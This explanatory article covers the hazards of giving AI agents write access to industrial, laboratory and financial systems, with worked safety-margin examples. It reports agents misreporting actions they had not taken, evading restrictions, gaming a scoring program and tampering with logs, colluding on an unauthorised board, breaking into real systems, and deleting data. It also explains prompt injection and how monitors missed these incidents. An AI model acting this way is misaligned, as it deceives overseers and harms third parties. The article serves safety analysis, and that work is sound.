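# Which physical systems are most dangerous to connect to autonomous AI agents

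## What makes it dangerous to connect an AI agent to a physical system?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as sending a command or a payment, as well as produce text. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. The model reads a goal and some data, chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again, often for many rounds before a person checks. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave such agents write access to a working air-handling plant in South Korea, and the agents changed its settings to adjust the dryness and temperature of a test chamber. Other agents run laboratory robots, move money or operate buildings.

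An AI agent carries out its own errors, whereas a chatbot's errors do harm only if somebody acts on them. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* starts from this difference and argues for automatic monitoring that can halt an agent mid-task. How much such monitoring can achieve depends on what the agent is connected to.

Much of this equipment is operational technology (OT). In its 2023 security guide, NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. OT includes factory controls, building automation, transport systems and electronic door locks. An industrial control system (ICS) is OT that runs an industrial process.

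### The control loop

Nearly all of this equipment works by control loops. A sensor takes a measurement, such as the temperature of a room. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries out the correction, and the loop repeats. A household thermostat does this with one sensor and one boiler. In an industrial plant, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors, applies fixed logic and controls pumps, valves or motors. Operators watch the process and change setpoints through a screen called the human-machine interface.

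Control loops also affect one another. In the plant that Joo and Kim studied, the chilled-water setpoint affects the supply water temperature, which affects the supply air, which affects the chamber. An agent that changes one setpoint can therefore change several quantities, some of them hours later.

According to NIST, control loops complete a cycle in anything from milliseconds to minutes, and people may be unable to keep up reliably. A language model can't keep up with the fastest loops either. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) leave the fast loops to conventional controllers and use the model only for slower supervisory decisions, some of which allow tens of seconds. So the agent usually chooses the setpoint, the target that the controller tries to reach. That arrangement is sensible, but a working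 controller will drive the process towards a bad setpoint just as efficiently as towards a good one.

### Four levels of access

What an agent can damage depends first on what its connection lets it do, and here four levels of access need separating.

- **Reading data.** The agent sees measurements and sends nothing back to the equipment.
- **Recommending.** The agent proposes an action, and a person decides whether to take it.
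- **Changing setpoints within limits.** The agent moves target values itself, inside a range that engineers have fixed in advance.
- **Changing control logic or safety functions.** The agent rewrites the rules by which the controller turns measurements into commands, or alters the protections that shut the process down.

An agent that only reads data and makes recommendations can still cause harm if a person believes a wrong answer. But the error doesn't reach the equipment unless someone acts on it.

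When an agent can change setpoints, safety depends on the fixed range it must stay within and on how well that range was engineered. Joo and Kim routed every command through a separate layer of software that checked which setpoint the agent had named, the permitted range, the size of the step, the hourly and cumulative change, the time since the last change, and whether a person had recently sent the plant a command. Over 14 runs, the layer refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen of the refusals concerned a setpoint the agent wasn't permitted to change, but the researchers had deliberately not told the agents which setpoint they could use, so these refusals are better evidence that the layer is needed than that the agents were reckless. The agents brought the chamber to its target in 12 of the runs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a temperature target can pass a range check and still be unreachable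 because the cooling is already at full power. They propose testing such a target in a simulation of the plant before acting on it.

An agent with access to control logic can remove the limits that keep a process safe. Safety functions usually run on a separate safety instrumented system, which shuts a process down when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the main controls are doing. An agent that can alter that system can remove the last automatic protection. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology environments.

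### Where each level sits in the Purdue model

Engineers describe the layers of an industrial network with the Purdue model, developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s. The layers run from field devices at the bottom to business networks at the top. CISA and the training institute SANS don't use the four levels of access above, but their descriptions of the layers suggest where each level fits in the model.

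| Purdue level | What sits there | Agent access that takes effect there |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5: business and enterprise networks | Office systems, corporate data analysis | Reading exported data |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, site management systems | Reading plant data; recommending to operators |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory control software | Changing setpoints within limits |
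| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Changing control logic |
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | None directly; the physical effects appear here |

In the Purdue model, levels 0 to 3 cover operational technology, and levels 4 and 5 cover ordinary office computing. According to SANS's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, devices nearer the physical process have more power over it but fewer security features, so they rely on the layers above for protection. According to CISA, language models and agents typically sit at levels 4 and 5, and simpler predictive models at levels 0 to 3. Joo and Kim's agents wrote setpoints to a running plant, which already put them well below level 4.

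Critics of the model hold that cloud services have made its hierarchy obsolete, and SANS concedes that a true gap between office and plant networks is now rare. The objection is a serious one for agents, because an agent may run in a distant data centre and still have a connection that writes to level 2. But the model is still useful for measuring how far down an agent's commands can reach, even where it no longer describes how the networks are connected.

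### Four properties of an action

Two agents with the same level of access can pose very different dangers. For example, an agent changes a number on a screen whether it is adjusting a setpoint in an office ventilation system or in a chemical reactor. Four properties of the action account for much of the difference in danger.

*Reversibility* is how completely, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo the effects of an action. For example, flicking a light switch is much more reversible than cracking an egg.

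*Time to harm* is the time between an action and the first irreversible damage. A running bath takes several minutes to overflow, whereas a glass pushed off a table breaks in less than a second.

*Monitorability* is how reliably someone other than the agent can see what it did and what happened as a result, in time to act. People nearby will quickly notice a pan boiling over in the kitchen, but a freezer that fails in a locked garage may go unnoticed for a week.

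*Reach* is how many people, sites or accounts one action can affect. For example, closing the valve under a road stops the water for the whole street, while closing a kitchen tap affects only one household.

European regulators ask developers to consider similar factors in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, these include a model's reach, whether a risk could develop faster than anyone can mitigate it, and whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

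The definition of monitorability specifies "someone other than the agent" because an agent's own reports can be false. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one of those runs, it issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its messages described five changes, four of them with confirming readings. An operator who relied on those messages would have had a detailed but false picture of the plant. The independent command log showed what had happened.

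### Three meanings of "reversible"

People use "reversible" to mean at least three things: that a command can be withdrawn, that the physical state can be restored, or that the consequences can be repaired. An action can be reversible in one sense but not the others. If an oven is set too high, the cook can turn the dial back in a second, but the oven needs perhaps half an hour to cool. The roast stays burnt, and the cook can at best buy another one, which repairs the consequences without reversing anything.

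A physical system can take hours to recover after a command is undone, which is easy to overlook if one is used to software. Classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) recounts it, counts an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. That definition leaves out how long the sequence takes and what happens meanwhile. Joo and Kim's safety layer could restore an old setpoint almost at once, but the chamber's temperature had a time constant of about three hours, so it took that long to cover nearly two thirds of the distance to a new value. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes between an agent's context (the text it is working from), which can always be rolled back, and the changes it has made outside, which can be rolled back only sometimes.

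*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a state is restorable only if a full record of it exists, the person or system responsible has the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper sorts agents' actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and puts changes to physical state in the second-worst, "hard to recover". That placement is a judgement rather than a measurement, because the experiments used files, databases and browser tabs. When another person edited a file after the agent had, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all eight tests. Similarly, a plant operator who restores yesterday's setpoint may upset adjustments that the night shift made around the new one.

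### When can a person still step in?

A person can prevent the harm only if there is time to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it:

**detection time + decision time + time the remedy takes < time to harm**

All the clocks start when the action takes effect. The remedy counts until it has worked, not until somebody has ordered it.

Suppose an agent opens the inlet of a tank with 10 cubic metres of free space, and liquid flows in at 1 cubic metre a minute. The tank will overflow after 10 minutes unless the inlet is closed. An alarm sounds at minute 6, when 4 cubic metres of space remain. The operator takes an average of 2 minutes to understand the alarm and decide what to do, and the valve takes 1 minute to close. With an average response, the valve closes at minute 9, one minute before the tank would overflow. But the operator will sometimes take 4 minutes, and then the valve closes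 at minute 11, after the tank has overflowed.

An agent can leave operators too little time to respond to an alarm, even if the alarm works and nobody changes its setting. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, concluded from a real overflow that engineers should set alarm levels from the pumping rate and the response time, so that operators have enough time. If the response takes 3 minutes and the inflow is 1 cubic metre a minute, the alarm must leave more than 3 cubic metres free. An alarm that leaves 4 cubic metres free is therefore adequate until the agent doubles the inflow, a change that might well be within its permitted range. If the alarm then sounds at minute 3, the tank overflows at minute 5, and the operator finishes responding at minute 6, one minute too late.

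If the level sensor fails and sticks at a low reading, the alarm never sounds, and the problem has to be detected some other way. If an operator walks past every 30 minutes, stopping the flow can take up to 30 + 2 + 1 = 33 minutes, by which time 23 cubic metres have overflowed. Even an operator who walks past at minute 8 is too late to prevent the overflow. An agent that reads the same sensor can't help, because its data show plenty of room in the tank. A second, independent switch can prevent the overflow by closing the valve automatically. If it is set to trip at 8.5 minutes, the valve closes at 8.5 + 0 + 1 = 9.5 minutes, before the tank overflows.

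Having plenty of time to prevent harm does not help if nobody can see the harm coming. This happened, without any AI, at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. Petrol was flowing into a tank at 550 cubic metres an hour, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty filling controls* (2006). According to the official account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the level gauge stopped registering the rise at 03:05, so its three alarms could not operate. The tank also had an independent switch, but maintenance staff had left it inoperable because they did not know what its padlock was for. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof, and just after 06:01 the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured and the fire burned for five days. The staff had had about two and a half hours between the gauge failure and the overflow, far longer than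 anyone needs to close a valve.

In the tank example with a working sensor, suppose the agent makes 20 changes a minute to valves and pumps across the site, and an operator checks them in order at 30 seconds each. The operator checks 2 a minute, so the backlog grows by 18 a minute. If the fatal change is the twentieth, made at the end of minute 1, the operator reaches it at minute 10, after a delay of 9 minutes. Deciding what to do takes another 2 minutes and closing the valve takes 1, so the response takes 12 minutes in total, while the time to harm is 10. If the agent had made the same change a minute later, the delay before the operator reached it would have been 18 minutes.

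The level alarm would still detect the rising liquid at minute 6 of filling. But the operator would have under 3 minutes to work out which of more than a hundred changes was responsible, and the agent might reopen the valve as soon as somebody closed it, in which case the operator would also have to stop the agent. This is why Joo and Kim's safety layer imposed a waiting time between changes and checked for recent commands from a person. Both are engineered limits, which are fixed technical restrictions that hold whether or not anyone is paying attention. CISA similarly warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

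### Why compare financial rails with physical systems?

Financial rails are the networks and ledgers that move money between accounts. The obvious objection to comparing them with power stations and laboratories is that they are not physical. NIST defines operational technology by its contact with the physical environment, and a bank transfer has almost none. Money is also unusually easy to replace, since a bank can credit back the exact sum but nobody can replace a burnt hand.

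The objection is right about the kind of injury, but the rescue condition does not depend on anything physical. Once a payment reaches settlement finality, the sender can no longer revoke it. Recovery then depends on the recipient, a bank or a court, so the payment fails Waghmare and Sufi's requirement that the responsible party can restore the earlier state alone. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions as irreversible, alongside deleting data. Some payments can be refunded or recalled, but the list is right to treat irreversibility as the risk. The harm can be public as well as private, since financial services are one of the 16 sectors on the US government's list of critical infrastructure, which NIST reproduces.

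A tank takes ten minutes to fill however fast the software runs, but a financial transfer has no physical delay of this kind. Any pause before the transfer becomes final exists because someone wrote it into the rules, and it can be removed.

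## Where are AI agents connected today, and how do they go wrong?

Most AI agents today work on software, and far fewer handle money, laboratories or machinery. Much of the evidence comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The study sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code, looking up a record or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. The next largest categories were business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, none of which is an industrial sector, and each made up a few percent of the calls at most.

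The researchers used Claude to classify the calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. The study counted any apparent human involvement, although the term strictly means that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

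Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged each cluster's scores.

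| Cluster of tool calls | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Responding to fires and giving fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The laboratory agents had the riskiest work in this table and the least autonomy, as they should. The trading agents are more worrying because they had about as much autonomy as agents that send meeting reminders, although a cryptocurrency transfer can be impossible to reverse. Claude rated their work only slightly riskier than sending reminders, perhaps because the sums were small or the trades never took place. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades went through, and it believes many of the riskiest calls in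 the sample were security tests. The chemicals in the laboratory work may also have been simulated.

### Why a small irreversible share is weak reassurance

About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls a day would take four irreversible actions daily.

The percentage also gives every action equal weight. If eight of an agent's 1,000 calls are irreversible, the percentage is 0.8% whether all eight send emails or one of them instead releases untreated sewage into a river.

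Long coding tasks lower the figure further. If an agent edits a file 200 times and then releases it once, it adds 200 reversible calls to the count and one that may be irreversible. Anthropic acknowledges that its method overrepresents this kind of work.

A more serious problem for physical systems is that Claude judged each call in isolation. Opening a tank's inlet is reversible until the tank overflows, so whether the action can be undone depends on what the agent and everyone else do over the next ten minutes, which a rating of the single call can't capture.

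Anthropic also left out any cluster with too few calls or customers, so rare uses are missing. If one water utility had connected an agent to its pumps, that agent would probably not have appeared.

The oversight figures have errors in both directions. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes wrong when it reported some, so Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The study also covers only one company's models over a few months, from late 2025 to early 2026.

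### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn is about 45 seconds long, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

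Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still oversee agents, but have moved from approving each step (being "in the loop") to letting the agent act without approval while they watch and step in (being "on the loop"). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* counters that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The data don't show whether the user watched an uninterrupted turn and was satisfied, or whether nobody was watching. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests they approve, may also explain some of the move away from approving each step.

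In the API sample, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because experienced users may bring the harder tasks. Claude Code partly made up for the reduced oversight by stopping to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic concedes that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

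Anthropic argues from these results that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The company sells the product that such a rule would slow down, and its evidence comes overwhelmingly from programming. Anthropic notes in the study that people can test and compare software before they release it. A programmer who interrupts an agent after a bad edit usually loses a few minutes' work, but a bad command at a plant may damage a pump before the operator can interrupt.

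### From reading to acting

For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. The study sorts the tools into three types: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. An action tool might edit a file, send money or steer a drone.

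Over those 16 months, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use. Software again dominated, with 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but Stein singles out financial transactions as a fast-growing and potentially high-stakes area, and tracked them in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Use here means downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran the tool. A public collection also would not include a private connection that a company builds for its own plant.

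Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools also make it harder to count agents in physical settings. If a building manager gives an agent a browser and a login to the heating system's web page, the agent is connected to the heating, but the tool still appears in the statistics as a browser.

There is much less evidence for plants and utilities. SANS presented a survey of industrial organisations in October 2026. The survey's announcement, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), lists the risk from cloud-connected AI with "write-back access to control systems" among its topics. This suggests that such access has moved beyond the laboratory, but the announcement gives no figure for how common it is. Joo and Kim's air-handling plant shows that an agent can control real equipment, but a single test plant can't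 show how many operators have done the same.

Adoption figures also go out of date quickly. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with coding agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Working around a restriction

Agents sometimes work around restrictions to complete a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude submitted sensitive forms that it should not have, got around a fee or access token that protected some data, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and evaded limits on its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude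 finds a way around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had no instruction against submitting forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

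The problem here was more a gap in a list of prohibitions than persistence. Such a list fails whenever its author overlooks something. Listing what the agent may do is safer, because the system then refuses anything that isn't on the list. Joo and Kim's safety layer worked this way, with a named setpoint and a permitted range.

The tip did no damage, since the site's records had it marked as spam and it never reached investigators. But Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than 11 weeks later. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

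*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate of circumventing restrictions at less than 0.01% of the model's responses. An agent that supervised a plant and responded once a minute would produce 10,080 responses a week, so a rate just under that limit would mean about one workaround a week. The true rate in a plant could be much lower or higher, because it depends on how often the agent runs into restrictions, and monitors can count only the cases they detect.

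### Pursuing a goal through other people's systems

A far larger incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had its own sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from everything else. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent several days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and some of them tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents exchanged information on an unauthorised message board.

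About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could get a better score, and were not acting out of hostility to Hugging Face. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the detailed record of an agent's reasoning and actions was not always genuine.

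Three people investigated at OpenAI for six days, concentrating on one week of activity that OpenAI had defined as in scope. They could establish much of what happened that week, but not how often agents behave like this in general.

Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all during hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

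In the worst of the four incidents, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. To test whether this belief drove its actions, the researchers re-ran the model from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

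A second model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but in most of the re-runs it continued the attack.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, so a false statement about internet access can't explain every such failure.

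All these tests asked the models to hack something, and Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards in its released products. Anthropic therefore considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. This is plausible for break-ins on this scale, but the false police tip came from a mundane task, so milder versions of the problem can occur outside hacking exercises. Newer models do better but are still unreliable. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two of its successors.

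The incidents also took a long time to find. One dated from January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then scanned some 481 million. It also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to judge that nothing was real. Anthropic has had more success with monitors that act during the task, which can prevent harm instead of only discovering it later. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

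### Destroying data by mistake

Agents can also do damage with access that people deliberately gave them. Stein notes that agents in everyday commercial use have deleted live databases, and that other mistakes exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein traces these accidents to the agents' tools, which let them send emails, run code and modify databases.

In one incident that Anthropic assessed, Claude Opus 4.7's target was a fictional company with a name similar to a real company's. The model found the real company and recognised that it was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network. The model then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Four separate runs attacked the same company. When the researchers re-ran the model with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, but it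 almost never raised the issue of permission unprompted.

Tests of coding agents suggest that newer models behave destructively less often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports a destructive behaviour rate of 18–25% for Mythos Preview, against 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. These tests used "prefill", in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's response and the model continues it. The rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often an agent deletes something in normal work.

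### Obeying instructions planted in what the agent reads

In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

The weakness arises because a language model receives everything as text in its context, including the user's request, the operator's rules, and the output of the agent's tools. The model has to infer which parts are instructions and which are information, and it sometimes gets this wrong. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes how a tool's output may go back into the context, where it influences the agent's next choice of tool. A conventional controller, such as a PLC, keeps its program separate from its data, so it will not start a pump because the words "start the pump" appear in an alarm message.

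Suppose a facilities manager asks an agent to summarise the week's emails from contractors, and one email contains an instruction to turn off the ventilation on the third floor. The agent might mention this odd request in its summary, as a human assistant would, or it might turn off the ventilation. The sender needs no password because the agent already has access to the ventilation controls.

Stein observes that agents are more likely to encounter malicious instructions when they browse the open web, and that they can act on them only if they have the tools to do so. Without control over the ventilation, the agent in the attack above could at worst write a misleading summary. Using separate agents for reading outside text and for acting therefore removes much of the danger, provided that the first can't simply pass instructions to the second. Criminals have already manipulated agents into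 leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Which failures would carry over to physical equipment?

None of the incidents at Anthropic or OpenAI involved a valve, a pump or a laboratory robot. Whether an agent would fail the same way with physical equipment depends on what caused the failure.

Prompt injection carries over most directly to physical systems, because a model can mistake text it reads for instructions whatever tools it controls. Researchers have already used planted text to make an AI assistant operate devices in a home. An attacker would have little opportunity to insert instructions if an agent received only numbers from sensors, but an agent running an industrial plant would probably also have to read maintenance notes, emails and equipment manuals to be useful.

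An agent that confuses two companies could presumably also confuse two pumps, since industrial sites have many pumps and tanks with nearly identical labels. A tank overflow can't be reversed by restoring a backup, as a database error sometimes can. The risk of confusing equipment is inferred from a similar mistake in software, though, and agents may find equipment codes easier to tell apart than company names.

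Confusing simulation with reality could also cause problems in plants. Vyas and colleagues sensibly propose that an agent test a change in a simulation before making it, but such an agent would switch repeatedly between a simulated plant and a real one. If it mistook the real plant for the simulation, it might try out the changes that the simulation is meant to rule out. Nobody has shown this happening in a plant. The simplest protection is to disconnect the agent from the real equipment while it is experimenting.

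Workarounds are harder to predict. An agent can get around a rule in its instructions and can sometimes exploit a flaw in software, but it can't command a mechanical relief valve to stay shut. It might still reach a forbidden result through permitted actions. For example, an agent barred from lowering the cooling setpoint might open a damper to let in cold air, which could freeze a pipe.

The break-ins are the least certain to happen elsewhere, because they occurred in exercises that called for hacking. But the human error behind Anthropic's four incidents could occur anywhere. People wrongly believed that a system was isolated and told the agent so. Operators who call a plant's agent "read-only" are making the same kind of claim, and engineers can check it by sending a harmless command through the agent's connection and confirming that the equipment rejects it.

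Joo and Kim saw false reporting in a working plant, so no extrapolation is needed. The OpenAI agents were trying to fool a scoring program, while the plant agent may just have been wrong. Either way, an operator needs a log that the agent can't write to.

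## What can an agent do inside an industrial plant?

At a refinery, chemical works, factory or power station, an agent's command reaches the machinery through a controller. This is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC) or part of a distributed control system, which links many controllers across one site. The damage a bad command can do depends on how fast the controller acts on it, how much time there is to correct it, and whether separate equipment will stop the process if nobody does.

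### From command to machinery

A PLC works in repeated scans. In each scan it reads its sensors, runs its whole program using those readings and its stored values, and sends new commands to the pumps, valves and motors. A scan often takes a few tens of milliseconds or less.

Suppose a PLC scans every 20 milliseconds and an agent changes a stored setpoint. The controller starts using the new value at the next scan. If the agent then takes 10 seconds to read the result and choose its next step, the controller will have run its program 500 times with the new value. The controller checks whether the value is sensible only if an engineer has written that check into the program.

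The scan can also cancel a command. If an agent switches on a pump directly, the program may calculate at the next scan that the pump should be off and switch it off again. An accepted command therefore doesn't prove that anything in the plant has changed, so the agent, or a person checking on it, has to check the process itself.

### Process safety time

Process safety time is the time between a failure in a process or its controls and the hazardous event that follows if no safeguard stops it. It resembles time to harm, but it ends at an event such as a fire or a rupture, so it doesn't cover lesser damage such as a spoiled batch. A turbine that suddenly loses its load can reach a dangerous speed within seconds, while a large storage tank may take hours to overflow.

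An agent can shorten the process safety time without causing any failure itself. Suppose a reactor runs at 150 °C and becomes dangerous at 190 °C. If the cooling fails, its temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, so the process safety time is 20 minutes. If an agent raises the setpoint to 170 °C to speed up production, that time falls to 10 minutes, and in practice to less, because reactions that release heat usually go faster as they get hotter.

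After this change the plant runs normally, and anyone can restore the old setpoint in a moment. But if the operators need 15 minutes to start the backup cooling, they can no longer cope with a cooling failure.

An agent that responds to faults also has to finish within the process safety time, because a recovery plan is useless after an explosion. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which agents plan the recovery from a fault. Fixed checks compare each plan with the plant's operating limits and interlocks, which are rules that block unsafe combinations of equipment states, and a simulation tests whether the plan would work. If the agents find no acceptable plan within a set time, a safety system takes over. The researchers tested the design only in simulation, on a mixing unit and a chemical reactor.

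### How safety instrumented systems work

A safety instrumented system performs each of its functions with its own sensor, safety controller and final device, such as a valve that cuts off the fuel. Engineers usually design these parts so that the valve moves to its safe position if the power fails.

Engineers assign each function a safety integrity level (SIL), which specifies how reliably the function must act when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 sets the following bands for functions needed no more than about once a year.

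| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a single function, such as cutting the feed when the pressure is too high, rather than to a whole plant. SIL 4 is rare in the process industries.

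These figures describe how often the function fails when it is needed, but the number of accidents also depends on how often it is needed. Suppose the pressure in a vessel becomes dangerous once in 20 years, and a SIL 2 function fails in 1 of 500 such cases. The vessel will then rupture about once in 10,000 years. If an agent's adjustments push the pressure to the danger point once every 2 years, a rupture will happen about once in 1,000 years, ten times as often, even though the function is as reliable as before. A plant that connects an agent should count its automatic shutdowns and treat an increase as a warning, even if every shutdown worked.

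### Which actions can be undone?

Most commands are easy to withdraw, but their physical effects vary much more.

| Action | How to withdraw it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Making a modest setpoint change | Restore the old value | Some hours of drift, perhaps a spoiled batch |
| Overfilling a tank | Close the inlet | Spilled liquid, pollution, fire |
| Overpressurising a vessel | Cut the feed or vent the gas | A rupture, a toxic or flammable release |
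| Running a machine outside its limits | Stop the machine | Broken bearings, blades or compressors |
| Disabling a safety function | Switch it back on | Any harm done while the plant was unprotected |

Bad commands can destroy machinery that takes a long time to replace, even when nobody is hurt. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who took manual control of valves in an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system and flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide, which destroyed them. The intruder also locked the operators out by changing the central controller's login details. The replacement compressors didn't match the originals, so engineers spent most of a week reworking the whole system. The valve positions caused the damage, so an agent that gave the same commands by mistake would have destroyed the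 compressors too.

An agent can also ruin the controller. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that researchers in an AI-assisted security experiment left a programmable logic controller (PLC) unusable when they tried to extend an attack on it. A saved copy of a controller's program is little help if the controller no longer runs.

Disabling a safety function does no damage by itself, and someone can reverse it in seconds. But it is the hardest action in the table to notice, because the plant runs as before until it needs that function.

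### What agents did with a real plant

Joo and Kim's trial, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, provides unusually direct evidence, although its plant tolerates mistakes well. The plant is commercial equipment that several research groups rely on daily. In eight runs, agents had to make the air leaving the test chamber slightly less dry, and in six they had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C.

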